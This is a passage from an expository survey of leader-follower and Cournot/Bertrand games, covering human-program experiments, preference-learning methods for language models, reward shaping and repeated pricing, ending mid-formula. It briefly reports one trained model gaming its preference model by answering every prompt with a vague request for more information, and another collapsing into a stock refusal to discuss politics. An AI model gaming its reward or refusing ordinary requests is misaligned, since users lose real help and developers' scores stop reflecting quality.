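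The comparison may be flawed, however, because the software recorded 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the heat map. If the program also took one step per sample, as the published procedure suggests, then it adapted 2.5 times more slowly with the heat map at the same nominal rate. That alone would have pushed play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### A program that finds the person's optimum

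A program can use the same kind of probing to help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) studied a game in which both sides have the same cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but only the person can see it. The program has to work out the best pair of actions from observed actions alone.

Suppose the program's initial guess is h = 0.3 and m = 0.5, while the true optimum is zero for both. In one trial, the program holds m at 0.5. The person settles at h = 0, and the program adopts that as its new guess for h. In the other trial, the program follows the rule m = 0.5 + (h − 0.3). The person can now lower m by moving the cursor to the left, and the best compromise is h = −0.1 and m = 0.1. The program adopts 0.1 as its new guess for m. This guess falls to 0.05 in the next round and keeps halving after that.

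Eighty people played this version from eight starting guesses, and three groups of 20 played versions with two-dimensional actions. The program's guesses approached the optimum in all of them, and the results closely matched simulations. The cost function makes the task fairly easy because the person's best h is the same for any fixed m. The researchers say the method also worked in pilot experiments with the formulas from the earlier games, but they don't report the data.

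A more serious limit is that the experimenters assigned the cost, as the researchers acknowledge. Outside the laboratory, people may not be minimising any stable quantity, and even if they are, nobody can check whether the program has found the minimum. The researchers propose testing the method on exoskeletons, because people tend to walk in ways that save energy and instruments can measure the energy they use. Another approach is to estimate the person's cost directly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people switched between active and passive phases of a tracking task. The program's estimate of how much they cared about their position rose to a steady level within about 15 seconds when they became active, and dropped quickly when they stopped trying.

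All of these programs are much simpler than a language model. A person can learn most of such a program's rule by sweeping a cursor across the screen for a second, but no user can try every prompt on a chatbot. A chatbot also changes mainly when the company updates it, using data from many people. The closest parallel to the program that adjusted its slope may be a company that tries several versions of a model on its users and keeps the one that scores best on the company's measure. Each user could respond sensibly to each version and still end up where that measure is highest. The experiments make this outcome plausible but did not test it.

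### Teaching a recommender

People can teach a recommendation system by skipping what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user has to think for this to be worthwhile. Users are the leaders in this model, and the algorithm is a follower that chooses recommendations to maximise the time users spend.

The difficulty is that users are inconsistent. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to start an item, but an impulsive part decides how long to continue. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of those songs is playing, this person listens for a long time, so the listening data favour the singer.

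Suppose this listener plays the singer's songs for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. Even an algorithm that has identified the listener perfectly will recommend the singer, unless the listener refuses the singer more than half the time. The listener loses something by refusing, because the singer's songs still have some value to them. Say a calm selection is worth 10 to the listener and one by the singer is worth 8.

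If most other users are fans who never skip the singer, the service plays the singer by default, and a single skip reveals that this listener is different. Skipping earns nothing now and 10 in every later step, while accepting earns 8 in every step. With a discount factor γ, skipping is better if

10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the user. Here it must be longer than 5. In general, if the better item is worth r_b and the tempting one r_a, the horizon must be longer than r_b/(r_b − r_a).

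A user with a shorter horizon accepts every tempting item, and the loss grows throughout the session. Such a user is formally the leader, but the outcome favors the algorithm. A user with a longer horizon accepts a small fixed loss at the start and then gets the better item. The required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when each wrong recommendation does the least harm. If enough other users share the listener's taste and would skip the singer, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start without anyone having to make a sacrifice.

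Shirali then adds a button that lets users signal disinterest at a small cost, such as an extra click. The click tells the algorithm what type of user this is, so the listener no longer has to refuse the singer completely. Accepting just under half the time is enough to make calm music the better recommendation. If the click costs 1, the listener gets about 4 − 1 = 3 in the first step instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The same calculation for other values of the tempting item gives:

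| Value of the tempting item (the better one is worth 10) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Clicking the button works only if the listener is also willing to refuse some songs. A listener who clicks it but then plays every song by the singer reveals their type, but the algorithm has no incentive to change its recommendations because the singer still holds their attention for longer.

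Shirali's results are theoretical, and the model assumes that users know how much they value each item and that the algorithm has accurate information about how every type of user behaves. A real recommender learns from noisy data and would rarely identify someone from one skip, so people probably need to plan further ahead in practice. A service that maximises listening time may also have little reason to offer the button. Some users who would otherwise accept every song by the singer would use it to get calm music instead, and would then listen for less time.

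## Training a model as a leader-follower game

In the experiments above, a person played against a program. Researchers also use leader-follower games to train models. In these games, the players are models or parts of the training procedure, and people only supply judgments. One reason to use them is that a single reward score can't represent some sets of preferences.

### Preferences that run in a circle

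Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and people compare them in pairs. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No reward model can match these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

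Majority preferences can form a circle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The percentages in the first example add up to 220%, but consistent rankings allow at most 200%, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three results. At least a fifth of the people must therefore have circular preferences themselves, perhaps because accuracy stands out in one comparison and tone in another.

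Training still produces scores in such a case, but they fit people's preferences badly. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the usual formula ranks the answers by their average win rate, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) relates to the Borda score from voting theory. The average is 60% for A, 55% for C and 35% for B. The fitted scores predict that A beats B 67% of the time, C beats B 63% and A beats C 53%, so in two of the three pairs they rank the less preferred answer higher. A model that maximises this score always gives answer A, although 70% of people prefer C to it.

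*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) points out that the winner also depends on which pairs people happened to compare. A gets the top score if nobody compared A with C, B gets it if nobody compared A with B, and C gets it if nobody compared B with C.

### Mixing answers, or revising a draft

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't score each answer separately. Two models answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. A preference model trained on human comparisons estimates this probability for any pair of answers.

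In the example, the equilibrium mixes A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:4, because each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 20 percentage points, C beats A by 40 and A beats B by 80, so the weights of A, B and C are 20, 40 and 80. This mix wins half the time against each answer, so no rival can beat it on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects the method to maximal lotteries in voting theory, whose probabilities preserve the group's disagreement. The disadvantage is that the same question gets different answers on different occasions.

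In Pásztor and colleagues' game, the leader answers first. The follower sees that answer and tries to give a better one.

| Leader's answer | Follower's best response | How often the leader's answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 30% |
| B | A | 10% |
| **C** | **B** | **40%** |

The leader picks C, the answer that loses least often to its strongest challenger, and the follower responds with B. The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the chosen answer before responding. In the patrol game, randomising helped the defender because the attacker knew only the probabilities.

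The follower's answer is an improvement only on the draft. Most people prefer B to C, but B has the lowest average win rate and loses to A 90% of the time. If a user is still unsatisfied and asks again, the follower responds to B with A, so someone who likes A best sees it by the third attempt. Three independent draws from the Nash mix would include A only 37% of the time. With only three possible answers, a program that never repeated one would also show A by the third attempt, but a real prompt has far too many possible answers to try them all.

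### Training the leader and the follower

In the training procedure of Pásztor and colleagues, each player has an objective:

leader's objective = chance that the leader's answer wins − τ_L × leader's distance from its starting point

follower's objective = chance that the follower's answer wins − τ_F × follower's distance from its starting point

The distance measures how far a player's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and τ_L and τ_F set the strength of the penalties. When both are positive, the game has a single equilibrium.

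One language model plays both roles. As the leader, it writes a draft in response to a prompt. As the follower, it receives the prompt, the draft and an instruction to improve the draft, and writes a second answer. The preference model compares the two answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each role more likely to win. In the main experiments, the follower's part of the update counts five times as much as the leader's, so the follower adapts faster and the leader learns against something close to a best response.

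Pásztor and colleagues built their preference model from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each quality, treating lower complexity and verbosity as better, and had the five models vote on each pair of answers. When they collected 20 answers to each test prompt, the votes formed at least one cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, for 57% of the prompts.

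They compared the method with a standard scalar-reward method and a Nash method, starting from small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the Stackelberg answers.

| Size of model | Draft against scalar reward | Draft against Nash | Revision against scalar reward | Revision against Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 61% | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 69% | 38% | 83% | 51% |
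| 3 billion | 66% | 36% | 80% | 49% |

Both game-based methods clearly beat the scalar reward. But the leader-follower method's advantage over the Nash method disappears at the two larger sizes, even though its follower writes a second, revised answer. The leader at 3 billion parameters was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might narrow the gap. The follower did learn a revision skill that the Nash model lacked. At the smallest size, it improved the Nash model's answers 60% of the time, while the Nash model improved its own answers 49% of the time when asked to revise them.

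Pásztor and colleagues also drew five answers from each small model, picked the best on each quality, and compared it with the best of five from the untrained model. The Stackelberg model won 77% of these comparisons, up from 74% with one answer each. The Nash model stayed at about 72%, and the scalar-reward model fell from 59% to 34% because it had collapsed into repeating one stock refusal to discuss politics.

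These scores are a weak guide to quality, because the same preference model provided the training signal and scored the results. On held-out comparisons, its component models agreed with human ratings 78% of the time for verbosity but only about 60% of the time for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. One Stackelberg model with 1.5 billion parameters and a lower follower weight won 85% of comparisons with its starting model by answering every prompt with a short, vague request for more information.

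In a larger test on outside benchmarks, training an 8-billion-parameter model raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, from 9% to 35% for drafts and 45% for revisions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, drafts rose from 67% to 72% but revisions fell to 62%. A revision can therefore score higher with the judge while following the user's instructions less well. The test included no Nash or scalar-reward model trained on the same feedback, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the leader-follower setup.

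### The reward designer as leader

In another version of the game, the leader is the designer, who chooses the reward, and the follower is the model being trained. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the designer may do better by giving the model a reward that differs from the true one.

The reason is the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With penalty strength β, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

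starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2, and β is 1. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Exaggerating the difference by using rewards of 0 and 3 offsets the model's initial leaning, raising the neutral answer's share to 69% and the user's average value to 1.69.

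An even larger reward would raise the share more, but it would also move the model further from its starting point, which makes reward hacking more likely. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict rewards to a range from 0 to a cap, B. The best scheme then gives the full B to every answer worth more than the average value the user gets from the trained model, and 0 to every answer worth less.

Raising one answer's reward slightly makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely in proportion. The user gains if the answer is worth more than the current average and loses if it is worth less, so the designer should set the reward to the top of the range in the first case and the bottom in the second. In the political example with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the two answers' values as required.

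With only two answers, the designer could get the same result by reducing the penalty to a third. With more answers, the two approaches differ because the threshold scheme gives the same bonus to every answer that meets a threshold, which is set separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten sample answers and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, so small errors near the threshold matter less.

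They tested the scheme without retraining the language models, by using the shaped reward to adjust word choices as the models wrote. They measured true reward with a public reward model, which stood in for the user. Its average score was higher than with the unshaped reward in all six comparisons, rising for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 2.97 to 3.29. GPT-4 rated the new answers as at least as good as the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons on average. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would both score 67% if a third of comparisons were ties.

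The calculation also assumes that the designer knows what the user wants. An annotator who expects the penalty to weaken the effect of their preferences has the same reason to exaggerate them, which is a problem that mechanism design studies.

### Followers that look for weaknesses

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a follower to represent errors in the training data. Its method, Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began, and widens the gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers.

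In SGPO, the follower can shift these gaps by at most ε on average, and it picks the shift that hurts the leader most. The leader chooses the model that does best after that shift. Chu and colleagues prove that the leader's loss relative to the best possible choice is at most 2ε under any shift of this size.

If the gaps can take any value, however, the game selects the same model as ordinary training. The follower's strongest attack is to move a tiny share of the gaps very far, which lowers the leader's payoff by ε whatever model the leader chooses, so the best choice doesn't change. Chu and colleagues report the formula behind this result but argue that it doesn't fit practical training, where they limit the range of the gaps. Any benefit from the follower must therefore come from those limits and from the approximations in the algorithm.

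In the experiments, a model started from 2,000 human-labelled pairs and labelled another 58,000 prompts itself over three rounds, while the follower reweighted the labels. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9% after training on the human labels alone and 24% with the full method. Without the follower it was 20%, so most of the gain came from self-labelling. The remaining difference is about as large as the effect of a minor technical setting, since using seven line segments instead of six to approximate a curve lowered the win rate from 23% to 19%. Flipping a quarter of the human labels raised a Llama model's win rate from 33% to 44%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise prevented overfitting, but such a large unexpected gain also casts doubt on how precisely these tests can measure the follower's contribution.

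Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the follower to search for mistakes in the preference model so that people can correct them. They trained five preference models on separate data. The leader tries to write an answer on which the five will agree whatever it is compared with, and the follower tries to write an alternative that makes them disagree as much as possible. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, since the five models' average verdict was right 92% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59% of the time in the tenth with the most. A language model, rather than people, supplied the verdicts counted as right.

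After training, 9.6% of the players' answer pairs both exceeded a fixed disagreement threshold and fooled the preference models, up from 4.4% before. But the untrained players fooled the preference models more often overall, in 34% of pairs compared with 19% after training. Even among the trained players' high-disagreement pairs, only 30% fooled the models. People checking pairs would therefore have found more errors per check in a random sample of the untrained players' pairs, although some of those errors may involve near-ties that matter little. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors makes the preference models more reliable.

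### What the game adds to two-level optimisation

A Stackelberg game with a fully informed follower is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the outer choice has to take into account the solution to an inner problem. Pásztor and colleagues prove that their game separates into two ordinary reward problems. The follower's best response to a draft depends only on that draft, whatever probabilities the leader uses to choose it, so each draft has a fixed score, its chance of beating that response. In the three-answer example, the scores are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. The leader therefore maximises a single score, which measures the worst-case win rate instead of the average.

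The other games reduce in similar ways. Wang and colleagues' follower is a formula, and Chu and colleagues' follower is a set of possible data errors with no interests of its own. Cai and colleagues describe leader-follower training as closer to bilevel or Stackelberg optimisation than to simultaneous self-play. They class training against a fixed opponent as ordinary optimisation, so the important difference is whether the opponent can adapt. Formenti and colleagues tested this and found that a follower trained against a fixed leader followed instructions less well than one whose leader kept adapting. This suggests that the adapting leader discouraged easy ways of causing disagreement.

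Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework is looser for social interaction, simulation and long-term change than for preference learning, where formal guarantees are stronger. For preference learning, Pásztor and colleagues' convergence result applies to the average of the models produced during training, while Formenti and colleagues' applies to the final model. Both results cover only players that adjust a table of probabilities directly, and neither carries over automatically to neural networks. None of these games includes people as players. The designers choose both sides' payoffs, so an equilibrium describes where training might settle and doesn't predict how users will respond to the finished model.

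The game is most useful for deciding which side should anticipate the other. Wang and colleagues make the reward designer the leader, which suits a reward that stays fixed while the model adapts. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reverses the roles for when developers repeatedly refit the reward model to judgments of the language model's latest answers. The language model then leads, because its answers determine the data the reward model learns from. A Stackelberg leader's update accounts for how current answers will change later rewards, an influence that is ignored if the update treats the reward as fixed.

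## Cournot and Bertrand competition: rivals who set quantities or prices

A Stackelberg leader can count on the follower's reaction. When neither rival sees the other's choice in time to react, each has to predict it. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this situation in 1838, using two owners of identical mineral springs who supply the same market. Joseph Bertrand criticised this analysis in an 1883 review, and the version in which rivals choose prices instead of quantities is named after him.

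### Choosing quantities

In the running market, the price is 130 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 10. The follower's best response in the Stackelberg game was to sell 60 units minus half of what the leader sold. In the Cournot game, the same formula applies to both sellers:

q₁ = 60 − q₂/2

q₂ = 60 − q₁/2

Putting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 30 + q₁/4, so each seller sells 40 units. The price is 50, and each earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

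If one seller produces more, the other maximizes its profit by producing less. An extra unit earns a seller the margin between price and cost, but it also lowers the price by 1 on every unit the seller already sells. When each seller produces 40 units, the gain and the loss are both 40. If the rival expands to 50 units, the margin falls to 30 while the loss on existing sales is still 40, so the seller cuts back to 35 units, where the two are equal again. Economists call quantities related in this way strategic substitutes. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, prove for a broad class of demand and cost curves that a seller cuts back by less than its rival adds, so expansion by one seller still lowers the price.

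The two owners would each earn 1,800 if they each sold 30 units, half the monopoly quantity. But each would then be tempted to sell 45, as a Stackelberg leader is once its follower has settled on 30. Cournot concluded that the owners could not keep to the monopoly quantity without a formal contract.

He also described how they might reach the equilibrium by responding to each other in turn. If one seller offered 60 units, the other would sell 30. The first would then respond with 45, and the next responses would be 37.5 and 41.25, getting closer to 40. At each step, the seller who responds wrongly expects the other to keep selling the same quantity. According to *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992), Cournot knew that these expectations were mistaken. The American economist Irving Fisher objected in 1898 that no businessman thinks this way, any more than a chess player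 expects the opponent not to interfere. His objection applies to the steps but not to the equilibrium, where each seller correctly expects the other to sell 40 units.

With n identical sellers, each one's quantity again equals the margin. If each sells q, then 120 − nq = q, which gives

q = 120/(n + 1)

price = 10 + 120/(n + 1)

The price is 50 with two sellers, 30 with five and 20 with eleven. It takes 119 sellers to bring it down to 11.

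### Choosing prices

Now suppose the sellers set prices. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, which makes as many units as they order, and the sellers split the market if their prices are equal. If both charge the monopoly price of 70, each sells 30 units and earns 1,800. A seller that drops its price to 69 sells 61 units at a margin of 59 and earns 3,599, almost twice as much. The other seller then gains by charging 68, and so on.

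At any shared price above 10, either seller gains by charging slightly less. When both charge 10, a seller that cuts its price makes a loss and one that raises it sells nothing, so neither has a reason to change its price. The only equilibrium is a price of 10, with 120 units sold and no profit. If prices have to be whole numbers, both charging 11 is also an equilibrium, because each earns 59.50 and would earn nothing by cutting its price to 10. Both charging 12 is not an equilibrium, because each earns 118 and could earn 119 by charging 11.

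Fisher, not Bertrand, first wrote that sellers would undercut each other until no profit remained. Magnan de Bornier shows that Bertrand saw no limit to the fall in price and concluded that the problem had no solution unless the owners joined forces.

Economists call the result a paradox because adding a second seller lowers the price from 70 to 10, while adding a third changes nothing. Two sellers who expect no profit also cannot recover the cost of setting up. Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *Price Competition in a Capacity-Constrained Duopoly*, point out that if each seller can supply the whole market at cost, at least half of total capacity stands idle, and it is hard to see why anyone would have built it. Wauthy (2014), in *From Bertrand to Cournot via Kreps and Scheinkman*, traces the paradox to the power of the buyers. In Bertrand's game, buyers compare prices and all switch for the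 smallest saving, whereas in Cournot's game they make no choices and an unexplained mechanism finds the single price at which everything sells.

The prediction holds up fairly well for simple learning programs. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard programs in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had prices close to cost. Pairs that also learned from the rival's price reached this level within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000. The main exception was a program that favours options it has tried too little to judge, which kept prices near the ceiling when paired with its own copy. Buyers may therefore pay more than the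 equilibrium price for a long time, even where prices eventually settle close to it. Prices set by some LLM agents do not end up near cost, for reasons related to repeated play.

### Products that are not identical

Most buyers don't switch for the smallest saving, because products differ and so do tastes. Experiments on pricing programs usually represent this with logit demand. Seller i's share of potential buyers is

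eᵛⁱ / (eᵛ⁰ + eᵛ¹ + … + eᵛⁿ), where vᵢ = (a − pᵢ)/μ and v₀ = a₀/μ

Here a is the quality of the products, pᵢ is the seller's price, a₀ is the value of buying nothing, and μ measures how much tastes vary. A seller that raises its price loses some buyers but not all. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) explains that without the option of buying nothing, sellers acting together could raise the price without limit.

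A small price rise earns more from each remaining buyer and loses the margin on those who leave. The two effects balance when

price − cost = μ/(1 − seller's share)

With quality 2, a cost of 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, two sellers each charge 1.47 at equilibrium, and the joint monopoly price is 1.93. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses these two prices as benchmarks for its pricing agents. When both sellers charge 1.47, each has 47% of potential buyers and the remaining 6% buy nothing. If one seller cut its price to 1.37, its share would rise to 57%, but its profit would fall by about 5%.

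Adding sellers lowers the equilibrium price but does not eliminate the markup. When this market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) has four sellers, the equilibrium price is 1.33. The price stays above 1.25 however many sellers enter, because each product still suits some buyers best. The markup disappears only as μ approaches zero, when the products become interchangeable and Bertrand's original result holds. The joint monopoly price rises instead, to 2.05 with four sellers, because buyers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing.

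*On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) proves that logit markets have equilibrium prices under broad conditions. When a product's value falls linearly with its price, as it does here, there is only one equilibrium. A researcher can therefore measure how far an agent's price lies above the competitive benchmark without choosing among several.

Prices of differentiated products are strategic complements, which means that when one seller changes its price, the other has a reason to change its own in the same direction. If one seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.93, the other's best response rises from 1.47 to about 1.66. Likewise, a price cut gives the rival a reason to cut its price too, whereas in the Cournot game a seller that increases its output gives its rival a reason to produce less.

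### Limited capacity

Undercutting is profitable only if the seller can serve the buyers it attracts. Suppose each of the two sellers in the running example has already paid 10 a unit for 60 units of capacity and can now produce up to that limit at no further cost. If both charge 10, each sells all 60 units and takes in 600. If one raises its price to 35, buyers want 95 units at that price. The cheaper seller can supply only 60, so the other sells the remaining 35 and takes in 1,225.

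The cheaper seller then earns more by charging just under 35, which starts a new round of undercutting. Once the price falls to about 20, a seller earns more by going back to 35. The economist Francis Edgeworth described this endless cycle in 1897. The pricing game has an equilibrium in which both sellers pick prices at random between about 20.4 and 35, and each takes in 1,225 on average. Osborne and Pitchik interpret this random pricing as sellers holding occasional sales. They also show that prices fall to the cost of production when each seller can supply the whole market, and that when capacities are small enough, both sellers charge the price at which they sell out.

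Kreps and Scheinkman asked how much capacity sellers would build if they knew that price competition would follow. In their game, two sellers choose capacities at the same time, learn each other's capacity, and then set prices. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that the game's only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's. In the running example, each seller builds 40 units and charges 50.

To see why, suppose the rival has built capacity for 40 units. If a seller builds capacity for 45 or fewer, both will charge the price at which they sell out, so the seller's profit is the same as in the Cournot game and is highest at 40 units. Beyond 45, the seller's average revenue stays at 2,025 while each extra unit of capacity costs another 10, so its profit falls below the 1,575 it earns at 45. Competition in prices can therefore produce Cournot's outcome if the sellers have to commit to capacity first. The cost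 of capacity can be very small compared with the cost of production, as long as it is not zero.

This result depends on who gets the cheaper units when there aren't enough for everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman assume that the cheaper units go first to the buyers who value them most, which economists call efficient rationing. Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, object that the Cournot outcome is unlikely to emerge in such markets.

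When the two sellers with 40 units each both charge 50, each takes in 2,000. If one raises its price to 65, buyers want 65 units at that price. With efficient rationing, the cheaper seller's 40 units all go to buyers willing to pay 65, so the seller charging 65 sells only 25 units and takes in 1,625. If the cheaper units instead go to a random half of the people willing to pay 50, half of the demand at 65 is left over. The seller charging 65 then sells 32.5 units and takes in about 2,113, more than it earned at 50, so both charging 50 is no longer an equilibrium. Davidson and Deneckere find that under random rationing, competition tends to be stronger than in Cournot's model, with sellers of unequal size and prices that vary at random.

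Later work narrowed the objection by finding conditions under which Cournot's outcome survives random rationing. *Elastic demand, sunk costs and the Kreps-Scheinkman extension of the Cournot model* shows that it does if sellers pay all costs in advance and demand is elastic at every price, meaning that a higher price always reduces what buyers spend in total. The higher-priced seller receives a fixed fraction of that spending, so it loses money by raising its price. In the running example, demand is not elastic at a price of 50, which is why raising the price to 65 is profitable. Lepore (2009) gives another such condition. But Wauthy calls the Kreps-Scheinkman theorem "as famous as it is fragile" and lists further cases in which it can fail, such as when sellers have different costs, choose capacities one after the other, or have to serve everyone who accepts their price.

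### The four games compared

Consumer surplus measures what buyers gain from trade. For each unit, it is the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. In the running example, it falls from 130 minus the price for the buyer willing to pay the most to zero for the last buyer, so the total is half the square of the quantity sold. The Stackelberg row uses the quantities derived earlier.

| Game | Total quantity | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus |
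|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 60 | 70 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Cournot | 80 | 50 | 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Stackelberg | 90 | 40 | 1,800 + 900 = 2,700 | 4,050 |
| Bertrand, identical products | 120 | 10 | 0 | 7,200 |

Moving from monopoly to Bertrand competition lowers the sellers' profit by 3,600 and raises the buyers' surplus by 5,400. The net gain of 1,800 comes from 60 additional units that buyers value above their cost but that a monopolist would not make. Moving from Cournot to Stackelberg competition raises the leader's profit by only 200, lowers the follower's by 700 and raises the buyers' surplus by 850.

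### Choosing a model outside markets for goods

Kreps and Scheinkman consider it "witless" to argue in the abstract about which model is right, because the answer depends on what players decide, when they decide it and what they know. A practical test is to imagine that one agent makes a slightly better offer. If that agent would win nearly all the business and could handle it, Bertrand's game with identical products is a good starting point. If it would win only a little more, the version with differentiated products fits better. Cournot's game fits when the agents commit to amounts before a common price or delay adjusts to the total.

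The Cournot model fits agents that share a computing cluster. Suppose that each job is worth 130 − Q to the agent that submits it, where Q is the total number of jobs, because every additional job slows down all the others. If submitting a job costs 10, the payoffs are the same as in the running market. Two agents submit 40 jobs each, although both would be better off with 30. Ten agents submit about 109 jobs in total and share a payoff of 1,190, although they could have shared 3,600 by submitting only 60. The model also fits road traffic if a few companies each route many vehicles, but a single driver has too little effect on traffic to be a Cournot player.

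The same mathematics describes sellers setting their output and AI agents sharing a computing cluster, but cooperation should be judged differently in the two settings. Sellers who restrict output together harm buyers, but when agents restrict their use of a cluster together, there may be no buyers to harm, and the restraint only removes waste. An agent trained always to hold back, or always to compete, would therefore do harm in one of the two settings.

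In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) study a network that divides its capacity in proportion to users' bids. If two agents each value the full capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium, receives half the capacity and has 0.5 left after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. Yao and colleagues count this as a gain in social welfare, but their measure leaves out the network operator, who receives less.

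Agents also may not play the one-shot equilibrium. When Yao and colleagues told agents running on Google's Gemini Pro to maximise their payoff in the current round, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. With a longer horizon, two agents settled close to the best joint outcome, but their prompt recommended low bids and told them to match low bids and punish high ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents would cooperate without such instructions.

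The Cournot analogy fits even less well if agents can see the current load before they submit jobs, because early movers then become Stackelberg leaders. It also fails if congestion makes agents use more of the resource. For example, software that resends a request whenever the reply is late adds traffic when the system is already slow, whereas a Cournot player would cut back.

Bertrand's game suits agents that offer nearly the same service to a customer who takes the best offer. A publisher might ask several AI agents to quote for translating a manual and choose the cheapest. Agents could also compete on waiting time or on how much personal data they ask for. If two agents have the same costs, the customer receives the whole gain. If one can do the job for 10 and the other for 20, the cheaper agent wins by quoting just under 20 and keeps almost 10. The customer's protection then depends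 on how good the second-best agent is.

This analogy requires the customer to be able to judge the quality of the work. If the publisher can compare quotes but can't check the translations, an agent can win by doing careless work at a lower price. Competition then pushes down quality along with the price. The analogy also fails if customers stay with a familiar agent out of habit, or if the agents belong to the same company and have no reason to undercut each other.

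Limited capacity can move price competition towards the Cournot outcome. *Price and Capacity Competition* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2006) models communication networks whose providers invest in capacity and then compete on price. An AI company that buys chips well before it sets prices for its models is in a similar position. The result then depends partly on how the company rations excess demand. Osborne and Pitchik show that if customers are alike, giving each one the same limited amount leaves a rival with the same demand as efficient rationing does. A usage cap for every customer works roughly this way and favours the Cournot outcome. A first-come, first-served queue is closer to random rationing, under which a competitor with spare capacity has more to gain by raising its price.

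## Repeated pricing: how AI agents come to charge more than competition predicts

In the one-shot Bertrand game, undercutting is profitable because the game ends before the rival can respond. Sellers who compete every day can respond to a price cut, and the threat of that response may be enough to keep prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high this way, without an agreement or any communication.

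### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose the two sellers in the running market both charge the monopoly price of 70 and earn 1,800 each per period. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger. They charge 70 until either seller charges less, and then both charge the one-shot equilibrium price of 10 forever. A seller that drops its price just below 70 takes the whole market and earns almost 3,600 in that period, but nothing afterwards.

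The cut therefore gains 1,800 once and loses 1,800 in every later period. With a discount factor δ, those losses are worth 1,800 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1,800 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals the gain when δ is 1/2. Sellers with a δ of 1/2 or more keep their prices high, and less patient sellers undercut.

The same comparison works for quantities. If each seller holds its output to 30 units, each again earns 1,800. A seller that expands to 45 earns 2,025 once, and both then return to the Cournot outcome, where each earns 1,600. The gain is 225 and the later loss is 200 per period, so restraint pays if

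200 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 225

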